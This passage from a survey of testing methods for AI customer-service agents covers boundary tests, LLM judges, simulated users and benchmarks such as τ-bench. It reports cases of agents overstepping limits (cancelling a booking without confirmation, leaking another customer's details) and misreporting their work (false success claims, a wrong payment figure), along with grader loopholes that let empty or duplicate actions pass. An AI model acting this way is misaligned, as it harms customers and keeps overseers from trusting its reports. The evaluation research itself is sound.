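The expected behaviour in a boundary test is partly a guess. AgentEval has no access to the policy, so the model that writes the test infers the rule from the agent's earlier behaviour and from what a careful business would probably want. If a shop deliberately lets customers cancel without confirmation, the tests could report those cancellations as failures.

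### What the tests covered and found

Lin and colleagues tried AgentEval on the four agents of τ³-bench, which adds banking to the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. To score the tests, they gave another language model, the *auditor*, the agents' source code, policies, databases and tool calls, none of which AgentEval could see. They repeated each experiment five times and reported averages.

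The functional tests covered 95% of the documented behaviours for the airline and retail agents, 87% for telecom and 72% for banking. The fixed schedule for the first four conversations made little difference. Without it, coverage was three percentage points lower in three domains and three points higher in the fourth. These differences are within the usual variation between runs.

To count the distinct boundaries covered, the auditor described each valid boundary test by its workflow, the rule involved, the customer's deviation and the criteria for passing, then grouped the tests that matched. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered from 38.8 (telecom) to 46.0 (airline) distinct boundaries.

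Lin and colleagues compared this with three variants that used the same kind of exploration but did not target the graph's nodes. One generated tests from the conversations alone. Another picked a random turn and prompted for a test that disturbed it. The third added a written summary of the graph to the prompt. For each variant, the last column of the table adds up the four agents' average numbers of runs in which a person confirmed a real fault.

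| How the boundary tests were chosen | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Runs with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations alone | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| Random turns | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
| Summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| Nodes of the graph (AgentEval) | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

Targeting nodes gave the highest boundary count for every agent. It reached 9.6 more boundaries than the variant that used conversations alone for the airline agent, but only 0.6 more for the telecom agent, whose results varied by four to six boundaries from one repetition to the next. Adding a summary of the graph to the prompt helped only for the airline agent, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the generator visit each node in turn.

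Covering more boundaries did not reliably expose more faults. Tests at random turns covered the fewest boundaries in every domain but revealed almost as many faults as AgentEval's tests. The fault counts are too small and variable to show that random turns are just as good, but they do make the number of distinct boundaries a doubtful substitute for the number of faults, which is what developers care about.

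Some of the faults were serious. In one boundary test, a customer asked the airline agent to cancel a business-class round trip for two, then withdrew the request in her next message. The agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In another, a customer demanded to see someone else's retail order, insisting it was hers. The agent refused, but its reply revealed the real owner's user ID and part of the delivery address, including the ZIP code. A functional test caught a smaller mistake when a customer exchanged a $94.01 kettle for one at $102.02. The agent gave the difference as $7.01 instead of $8.01, charged $8.01 to a gift card, and then reported that the customer had paid $7.01.

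AgentEval is fast enough to run for each new version of an agent. Boundary testing took from 36 minutes for the retail agent to 1.8 hours for the banking agent, including exploration. A team can also keep the finished tests and skip the exploration next time. On a real service, however, `reset` only starts a new chat, so someone has to restore any booking that the last run cancelled before the same test can run again.

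### How many of the reported failures are real

The judge's false-alarm rates look low, at 1–6% for functional tests and 3–7% for boundary tests, depending on the agent. The formula is

FAR = FP / (FP + TN),

where FP is the number of runs that the judge failed although the agent had behaved correctly, and TN is the number it rightly passed. The auditor decides which runs belong in each group, so the rate is only as good as the auditor.

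Lin and colleagues manually reviewed the runs in which the auditor had agreed with the judge that there was a fault. Across all agents and repetitions, there were 69 such functional runs and 81 such boundary runs. The review confirmed faults in 43 functional runs and 43 boundary runs. In the other 64 runs, the auditor and judge, which are language models from different families, had agreed on a fault that a person could not confirm.

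If the agent behaved correctly in the rejected runs, those runs are false alarms that the published rates leave out. For the boundary tests, the published averages imply about 35 false alarms among roughly 790 runs where the auditor found no fault, or about 4%. Adding the 38 rejected runs raises the rate to about 9%. The correction is smaller for the functional tests.

Because most runs contain no fault, even a 9% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of real failures. By the same estimate, the judge failed about 116 boundary runs, of which 43 revealed a confirmed fault. A developer who investigated every failure would find a real fault a little more than a third of the time. The share could be lower in practice, because the rates cover only tests that the auditor had accepted as valid. A real black-box tester has no auditor to remove invalid tests, which made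 up 2–11% of the boundary tests.

The review covered only runs that both models had marked as faulty, so it did not measure faults that both missed. These numbers are good enough for a team with time to read the failures, but not for an automatic rule that blocks a release whenever a test fails.

### Faults that leave no mark in the conversation

The four agents contained few real faults, so Lin and colleagues also planted some. They started from valid tests that the original agent had passed, then introduced faults that those tests should reveal.

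| Planted fault | Caught on average |
|---|---|
| A wrong value or a skipped check, edited into one reply of a recorded conversation | 74.3 of 89 |
| A changed rule in the agent's instructions | 28.0 of 32 |
| A tool that returns or writes wrong data | 17.0 of 29 |

The figures measure how often AgentEval catches a fault when it already has a relevant test, but not how often it would have one.

Faulty instructions are easier to catch than faulty tools because they usually change what the agent says. If someone deletes the confirmation rule, the agent no longer asks "Shall I go ahead?" The judge can see a tool's fault only through the agent's replies. The retail agent often ignored a wrong value from a tool and worked out the right one from context, so its reply was correct and the judge passed it. At other times it noticed that something was wrong and transferred the customer to a person,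 which the judge marked as inconclusive. Both reactions were sensible, but they kept the test from reporting the broken tool. On average, AgentEval caught only 3.4 of the 8 faulty retail tools.

Even these faults were relatively easy to detect, because Lin and colleagues planted only faults that could show up in the messages. Suppose a refund tool pays out $40 when the agent requests $60, and reports success. The agent tells the customer that $60 is on its way. The judge would receive the same text if the tool had worked, so a more capable judge would do no better. The same is true when an agent cancels both order 1042 and kettle order 1047 but mentions only 1042. A follow-up question about open orders might expose this mistake, but only if the tester thinks to ask it and the agent reads the records correctly.

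Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how misleading a judge's results can be when only the chat is visible. He copied correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of his six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type.

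This looks like partial detection until one compares it with the original runs. Mohammadi subtracts one rate from the other:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of the matching correct runs flagged).

Δ was zero for all four types. The judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. When Mohammadi showed the same model every tool call and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. AgentEval's judge reads the whole conversation, so it sees more than Mohammadi's did without the tool calls, but it still can't detect a fault that leaves every message unchanged.

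Tool calls can reveal an agent's false claims as well as its hidden actions. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan et al., 2026) placed 3,300 simulated phone calls to eleven voice agents for a fictional bank and gave a judge both the conversations and the tool calls. One agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the trace contained only the new order. The judge's explanations described at least 27 such contradictions among 1,290 failed criteria (about 2%). This count leaves out any mismatch the judge did not spell out.

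A trace with tool calls also shows whether the agent followed the right procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a run where an airline agent cancelled a reservation but never looked it up again to verify the change. The final state was correct and the benchmark gave full marks. A customer reading the chat could not have known that the agent skipped this check.

Judges can still be wrong even with more evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five judge models read full traces, including the tools' responses, and tried to tell false successes from real ones. Their best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. Mohammadi's judge had been told to check each step, but these judges still did poorly when explicitly told to verify the agent's work.

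### Searching over single messages

AgentEval focuses mainly on reaching a particular point in a conversation, while *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the wording of a single message. *STELLAR* describes a message by features such as politeness, slang, filler words, missing words and the kind of restaurant the user wants. For an in-car navigation assistant, 13 features allow more than 11 million combinations, far too many to try them all.

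STELLAR therefore searches with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 20 random combinations of features, has a language model write each one as a short request, and scores the assistant's responses. It then keeps the combinations that produced the worst responses, swaps features between them, changes a few at random, and repeats this for two or three hours. In tests of several language models and two navigation assistants, one of them from BMW, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as simpler methods. Its check for navigation also uses a structured list of the places the assistant recommends, so it needs slightly more than the chat.

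A search that rewards only failure tends to keep finding the same failure. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues addressed this in a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), by also rewarding messages that differed from earlier failures. On an open-source navigation assistant, the best version of the new search found about a third fewer failures, but in samples of equal size, its failures covered 86% of the known groups of similar failures, up from 75%. Neither the original search nor the new one generates back-and-forth conversations, so neither can test what happens when a customer changes her mind at the confirmation step.

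### Looking at the application as well as the chat

A tester who cannot see tool calls may still be able to open the application that the agent changed. Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, automate this for agents that handle email, files and personnel questions. SpecOps operates them as a person would, with a keyboard, a mouse and screen captures, and divides the work between specialised language-model agents:

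1. Two agents write a scenario and review it. In one, the user wants to reply to David's email with the third-quarter projections. The reviewer notices that no projections exist and adds them to the setup.
2. Another agent prepares the environment by sending David's email to a real Gmail account.
3. A third gives the request to the agent under test and records the screen whenever it changes.
4. An investigator opens the sent folder and reports what is there, and a judge compares this with the expected result. In the example, the agent had sent the reply but signed it "[your name]".

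The investigator gives SpecOps evidence that AgentEval does not have. If the agent claims to have replied but sent nothing, the sent folder shows it. In 99 tests of five publicly available agents, SpecOps reported 164 real bugs and 15 false ones, and missed 26 that human reviewers found in the same runs. A test cost about $0.73 and took less than eight minutes.

Keeping the tester's job separate from the agent's was important. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the whole testing task to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, it reported no bugs. In one case, the agent under test failed to back up a folder, and AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself.

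SpecOps evaluates whole tasks and does not look for workflow boundaries, so it would not systematically try saying yes too early or withdrawing a request. It also needs an account that the tester can fill with invented data and inspect afterwards. A tester can create such an account in Gmail, but a shop's customer cannot open the shop's order database, and her order page may not show everything the agent changed.

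## How does a simulated user lead the agent to a tool call?

A fixed script fails when the agent asks a question the tester did not foresee. If the script answers a request for a ZIP code with "Yes, go ahead", the agent may take this as consent and cancel an order the customer never chose to cancel. The tester could add a branch for the ZIP code, but would also need branches for the email address, the reason for cancelling and every sequence in which the agent might ask for them.

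A simulated user avoids this because a language model writes each customer message after reading the agent's last reply. The simulated user needs a goal, facts to disclose only when the agent asks, a manner of speaking and a stopping rule. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) published the instructions they use in *τ²-Bench*. General guidelines tell the model to reveal information gradually, never to invent facts, and to write an end marker once it has met the goal. Each task adds the reason for the contact, what the customer knows and does not know, and how to behave.

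In one retail task, the simulated user, Ivan Hernandez, asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it, or the whole order if the shop can't cancel a single item. He will cancel the whole order only if the refund goes to a gift card. The shop's policy sends refunds to the original payment method, so the agent should cancel the order only if he paid with a gift card. He also doesn't remember his email address, which tests whether the agent can find him by name and ZIP code instead.

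τ-bench, the 2024 original, put all this into a short paragraph. Steel.dev's *tau bench* page quotes one about a patient, shy customer who wants to return a portable charger but, before confirming, decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet too. A fixed script can't time that change of mind, because the right moment depends on when the agent asks for confirmation.

### The disclosure that completes the call

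The τ²-bench retail policy is stricter than the kettle shop's rule. The agent must identify the customer, check that the order is still pending, and obtain one of two accepted reasons for cancelling. It must then list the details and wait for the customer to say yes.

Suppose the customer placed both kettle orders on Tuesday. Order 1042 is going to her own address and order 1047 to her sister's. The simulated user's goal is to cancel order 1042 and keep order 1047. It has the customer's name, her ZIP code and each kettle's destination, but not the order numbers. It writes short, friendly messages and stops once the agent reports that the cancellation is complete.

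| What the agent asks | What the simulated user discloses | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| How it can help | She wants to cancel the kettle she ordered on Tuesday | Ask who she is |
| Her email address, or her name and ZIP code | Her name and ZIP code | Find her account and two pending kettle orders |
| Which kettle she means | The one going to her own address | Fill in the order number, 1042 |
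| Why she wants to cancel | She no longer needs it | Fill in the reason |
| Whether to cancel order 1042 and refund her card | Yes | Call `cancel_order` |

The agent needs the delivery address to tell which of two possible order numbers is correct. Until the user gives it, the agent can only guess. Her final "yes" adds no information to the call, but the policy requires it before the agent can make the call.

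A simulated user that gives all of this in its first message would still lead the agent to `cancel_order`, but the test would no longer check whether the agent asks which kettle she means. The stopping rule matters just as much, because if the simulated user ends the conversation in the same message where it says yes, the agent never gets the turn it needs to make the call.

### When the customer has tools too

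A shop's agent can cancel an order by itself, but a phone company's agent needs the customer to restart her own phone. τ²-bench therefore has a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. Barres and colleagues, most of them at the customer-service agent company Sierra, gave the agent 13 tools for the phone company's records and the simulated user 30 tools for a simulated phone. Half of the user's tools only read the phone's status.

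They describe the setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared world that none of them sees in full. The state *S* combines the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation. On each turn, one side sends a message or calls a tool. A transition function

𝒯 : *S* × *A* → *S* × *O*

takes the state and the action, and returns the new state and what each side observes. The agent learns about the phone only through the customer's messages.

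In one task, the simulated user plays John Smith, a customer who reports that his phone has no service. Before the conversation, the test turned on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The agent looks up his account and asks about the phone's connection. The simulated user calls a tool that reads the network status, then reports that airplane mode is on. At the agent's request, it turns airplane mode off, finds there is still no signal, checks the SIM card and reseats it. The test passes if the phone's final status is "connected". The agent made only one call, to read the account, and the simulated user made both changes to the phone at the agent's request.

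A program builds these tasks from small problems, each with functions that create the problem, solve it and verify the solution. The program combines problems that can occur together and checks that the phone works only after all the solutions have been applied. It produced 2,285 tasks, and Barres and colleagues used 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks on a single attempt, but only 34% in telecom. To measure how much of the difficulty came from sharing control, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. Sharing control lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini.

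Having to guide someone explains only part of that drop. The agent also got the criteria for success from the written summary, and a customer may not explain these at the start. Working out the repair was difficult too. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent the correct sequence of steps but left the phone with the customer, scores rose, especially for o4-mini.

The customer's manner also seemed to affect how well agents did. They did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. But each task had only one randomly assigned persona, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

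#### The successor's current position

The telecom results are now out of date. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard had Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, so the domain no longer separates the best models. In the banking domain of Sierra's successor benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, the agent must find the right procedure among 698 documents before it acts. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Even when agents received the relevant documents directly, the best result was only 40%. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Banking is therefore still hard, though gaps this small are weak evidence of which of the three is better.

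τ³-bench also includes a simulated caller, which Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, gave a range of accents, background noises and habits of interrupting. According to Sierra, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions, compared with about 54% for text models that do not reason before replying. A caller can disclose exactly the right fact and still not get her order cancelled, because one misheard letter in an email address prevents the agent from finding her account.

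### How simulated users go wrong

A simulated user that doesn't follow its instructions can cause the agent to fail. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
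| Airline | 100 | 13 | 34 |
| Retail | 50 | 6 | 14 |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 | 5 |

In the airline domain, 15 of the 47 errors were invented or misstated facts, and 11 were omitted instructions. One simulated customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if her outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for other flights. In a retail conversation, the simulated user confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the change. The benchmark scores such a run as the agent's failure. If 12–13% of conversations contain a critical error, a perfect agent would score only about 87% in these two domains.

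Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone. A model that must call a tool to read the signal strength has less opportunity to make it up. The tools did not stop the simulated user from ending the conversation early, which accounted for all eight telecom errors. In each case, the simulated user wrote the transfer marker before the agent had called the transfer tool.

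These counts don't measure whether a simulated user behaves like a real customer. It can follow every instruction and still be more patient, precise or forthcoming. Checking this requires having people play the user in the same conversations.

### Simulated users compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with three people attempting each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching a maximum of 77.8%.

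A simulated user can make the agent's work easier than a person does. In one task, the user wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when the agent later asked which order the purifier was from, the person replied "I am not sure." GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, wrote full sentences, said before being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. Its conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the person.

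| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politeness, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turn each pair of rates into a similarity score. If *H* is the rate for people and *M* the rate for the model, the score is

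200 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48 out of 100. A combined index includes these scores and two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people compared with each other reached 92.7.

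Telling the model to act more like a person did not fix this. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The combined index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

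Simulated users are also poor substitutes for a satisfaction survey. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. People judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful. Some of those checks may have been wrong, and in other runs the agent may only have sounded as if it had finished.

#### Which customers, and whose mistakes?

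Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with a simulated user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% with simulated users by design, and it was 45.2% with American participants.

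The averages are close, but the results for individual difficulty levels are not. Seshadri and colleagues measure the mismatch with

ECE = Σᵢ *wᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with people and simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Across all six levels, the average gap was 15.1 points.

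The task selection exaggerates the gap at the extremes. A task that failed all five runs would probably succeed occasionally in five more, even with the same simulated user. Selection explains less of the gap in the middle, but with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

The agent's success also varied with the user's dialect. In the United States, it succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Testing with a single simulated user produces one score, which cannot show how success varies between groups. Translating the benchmark does not necessarily help, since *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of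 τ-bench, reports that machine translation of the original into other languages led to unnatural conversations.

Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent solely responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. Customers caused 62.2% of the failures with people, through misunderstandings or by leaving out requests. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few cases where the agent needed to notice that something was missing.

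Paid participants also differ from real customers. A participant can forget that she was supposed to return two items, which is less likely for a customer who has two unwanted items at home. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having an LLM judge remove conversations with poor role-playing, but this may also have removed some of the confusion that real customers show.

### Which conclusions survive

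The main reasons to use simulated users are cost and repeatability. With GPT-4.1 as both user and agent, a τ²-bench conversation cost about 15 cents, and running every task once cost about $40. Recruiting 451 people to test each new version of an agent would be impractical. A simulated user can also start from the same instructions and database every time, though its exact words vary.

A simulated user can also play customers who are hard to recruit on demand. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that varies 23 traits, including patience, use of slang and frustration. The system can also make requests so vague that the customer never names what she wants and the agent has to ask. Agents' rate of achieving the customer's goal differed by 15.8 percentage points between personas. An LLM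 judged success, and nobody compared the personas with real people, so the difference is better evidence that a customer's manner affects the outcome than of how any real group would fare.

Some findings don't depend on how realistic the simulated user is. If the simulated user says that the kettle is going to its own address and the agent cancels order 1047, that mistake would harm a real customer too. Comparing two versions of an agent against the same simulated user is also reasonable when the difference is large. But a success rate of 78% with simulated users does not mean that the agent will serve 78% of real customers correctly. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

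Both comparisons with people used only one agent, so neither tested whether several agents would rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. This matters more as simulated users take on more of the judging. For example, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asks AI systems to build complete customer-service agents, then scores those agents with simulated users the builders have not seen. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

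## How is success judged when actions matter?

Suppose five agents each handle the request to cancel order 1042, for a kettle, and all five finish by telling the customer that the order is cancelled. The tester has written a *reference solution*: find the customer by name and ZIP code, open order 1042, tell her which order will be cancelled, wait for her to say yes, then call `cancel_order`.

- **Same route:** the agent does exactly this.
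- **Other route:** the agent finds her by email address and opens both kettle orders before cancelling the right one.
- **Extra change:** the agent follows the reference but also changes the delivery address on order 1047.
- **No action:** the agent never calls `cancel_order`.
- **No question:** the agent makes every call in the reference but cancels without asking her to confirm.

Only the first two should pass. The table gives the verdicts of six common checks.

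| Check | Same route | Other route | Extra change | No action | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls match the reference | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Final database matches the reference's | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Tests on what changed in the database | Pass | Pass | Fail, if a test covers addresses | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Milestones and minefields | Full score | Full score | Zero, but only if a minefield covers the change | Low score | Full score (wrong) |
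| Write actions match the reference | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| LLM judge reads messages and calls | Usually pass | Usually pass | May miss the change | May accept the agent's claim | Fail, if told to look for a confirmation |

The last column is wrong in five rows because the missing question is a message, and those checks look mainly at calls and records.

### Matching the calls

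The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which ranks models by how well they call functions, started with the simplest of these checks. It parses a call into a function name and arguments, then compares them with a reference answer. A call *f*(*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) matches if *f* is the expected function and every argument *aᵢ* belongs to *Vᵢ*, the set of acceptable values for that argument. If the reference answer is `cancel_order` with order 1042, a call to cancel order 1047 doesn't match.

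This needs no running service, and a failed test shows which function or argument was wrong. It suits short tasks. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,000 tests in that year's BFCL, averaging 0.78 calls each. The average is below one partly because some tests offer only irrelevant tools, and the agent should call none.

In a longer conversation, exact matching rejects agents that did nothing wrong, such as the one that found the customer by email. A tester can loosen the rule by requiring only that every reference call appear somewhere in the run, which τ²-bench offers as an option. But the looser rule passes the careless agent that also changed the address on order 1047, because that agent made all the expected calls.

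Checking that every call succeeded is no better. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to update Alice's address but updates Bob's instead, without any tool returning an error.

BFCL's multi-turn tests, added later in 2024, execute the calls on simulated systems and compare the resulting state with the reference state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later audit, EigenData, covered BFCL's tool definitions, implementations and reference answers, and also proposed judging by outcome.

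### Comparing the final database

τ-bench, which Sierra released in June 2024, compares databases. The benchmark's software executes the reference actions on a fresh copy of the starting database, which gives an expected final state *S\**. The agent's run ends in some state *S_T*. The reward is

*r* = 𝟏[*S_T* = *S\**] × 𝟏[the agent's messages contain all the required information],

where 𝟏[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the kettle task the required information might be the refund amount. An agent that cancels the right order but never gives the amount scores 0, and so does one that gives the amount and cancels nothing.

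τ-bench uses its reference actions only to produce the expected database, so an agent that leaves the same records through different actions gets full marks. Lu and colleagues overstated the requirement when they wrote that the agent must match a single predetermined sequence of actions.

The comparison covers the whole database, so it catches most unintended changes without the tester having to predict them. However, the tester must know the one correct final state. If the shop records a reason for each cancellation and the customer's explanation fits two of the permitted reasons, an agent fails if it picks a different one from the tester. The comparison also has to ignore fields that differ from run to run, such as timestamps.

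Comparing the final state with *S\** is less reliable when the agent should refuse a request and change nothing. *S\** is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing also matches it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which τ-bench scored empty responses as successful on some tasks.

The grading program can also go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that the program has to execute the reference actions to know what to expect, so it touches the same database it is grading. If a cancellation from the reference actions leaks into the agent's copy, an agent that did nothing could pass. Two states can also differ in ways the check doesn't compare. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* found two accepted final states in which the same later API call gave different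 results, because the comparison had left out the state of the random number generator.

#### Scoring the difference

Fei and colleagues compare changes instead of whole databases. If *S₀* is the starting state and *S_g* the state after the reference run, the target is

Δ = Diff(*S₀*, *S_g*),

a list of everything the reference added, deleted or modified. A run passes if its own list of changes is equivalent to Δ, with nothing missing and nothing extra. For two runs that start from the same database, this amounts to the same test as comparing the final states. The advantage is that a list of changes also allows partial credit, which Fei and colleagues use to train agents:

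*R* = |matched changes| / (|target changes| + *U*),

where *U* is a penalty for unexpected changes, weighted by size. Say that cancelling order 1042 changes two fields, its status and its refund. The agent that also changed the address on order 1047 made one unexpected change, so it scores 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Had it deleted the whole record of order 1047, with 12 fields, it would score 2/(2 + 12), or 0.14. An agent that did nothing scores 0. For training this is sensible, but a shop would hardly call the 0.67 run two-thirds successful.

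#### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

In 2025, τ²-bench (Barres et al.) added a telecom domain to the original retail and airline domains. Besides the database comparison and the required information, it allows assertions about the final state, plain-language assertions about the conversation, and call matching. Each task uses whichever checks suit it.

The telecom tasks use only assertions about the state, such as one that the phone's service is connected. These are easy to generate automatically, and any repair that works will pass. But they can miss unwanted changes that a full comparison would catch. If the agent restored John Smith's service but also moved him to a more expensive plan, the assertion about his connection would still hold.

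τ³-bench followed in 2026 with banking and voice, and Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across its four domains. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), who built the banking domain, returned to checking changes in the records. According to Sierra, success depends on whether the agent opened the dispute, froze the card or issued the credit, and not on how convincing the conversation sounded. The release also corrected many older tasks. It needed to, since *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks.

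### Testing what changed

AppWorld is a 2024 benchmark in which agents call the APIs of simulated everyday apps, such as a payment app and a music player. Its tests are small programs that compare the database before and after the run to check for required and forbidden changes. They don't check the agent's calls, so any sequence of calls that produces an acceptable result passes.

In one task, the agent has to send a payment request to each colleague who hasn't paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which tables changed, that no existing request was edited or deleted, and that each new request has the right amount for its recipient. Tests like these can let a harmless field vary, while a comparison with one exact database can do so only if it is set to ignore that field. But someone has to write the tests and anticipate how an agent might make changes the task didn't call for.

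Abrich examined how well they had done this by taking a correct run, introducing one error, and seeing whether the tests rejected it. Abrich's company develops tools that check the effects of automated actions, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the audit inspected the saved data separately before counting any error as missed.

Across 48 AppWorld tasks, the tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work but were less reliable at catching extra writes. Abrich repeated the last write in each task, which added another write in only 15 of them. The tests rejected 9 of those 15 runs and passed 6. The six passing runs came from two templates with three variants each: the dinner task, where one colleague received the same request twice, and a task where the agent added the same song to a queue twice.

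The dinner test missed duplicates because it indexes new requests by recipient, so a duplicate replaces the original in its index, and it never counts the requests. When Abrich added a line to each template to count the new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. A shop could make the same mistake with refunds by checking that order 1042 has a refund of the right amount without checking that it has only one.

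Of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those sent the same request twice. All 29 failed, 9 of them on a test that counted requests, so these runs show no sign that duplicates inflated scores. However, the runs came from tasks other than the dinner template, where a duplicate request would earn the full reward, and three methods for training agents use a set of tasks that includes that template.

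#### When the evidence disappears

WorkArena tests agents in business software through a web browser. Its check for collateral changes often fails for a different reason. A script in the page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field had been filled in.

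Checking after every step caught some of them but passed all eight runs in which the agent filled an extra text field, or a field that links to another record, just before submitting. A modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected every run with an extra field, so the rule itself was correct.

### Milestones and minefields

A database comparison gives a score of zero to both an agent that did nothing and one that failed at the last step. Lu and colleagues at Apple wanted to score progress, so ToolSandbox, their set of tasks on a simulated phone, uses *milestones*, which are events that must occur during the run, and *minefields*, which are events that must not.

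In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after the setting changes.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database then contains a message to the right number, with roughly the right text.

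Milestones can refer to calls or records, and their order is fixed only where it matters. A program scores how closely each turn matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then searches for the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average score without breaking the required order. An agent that turned on the service and found the contact but never sent anything would get about 0.5.

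Minefields work the same way, except that touching one wipes out the score:

score = score₊ × 𝟏[score₋ = 0],

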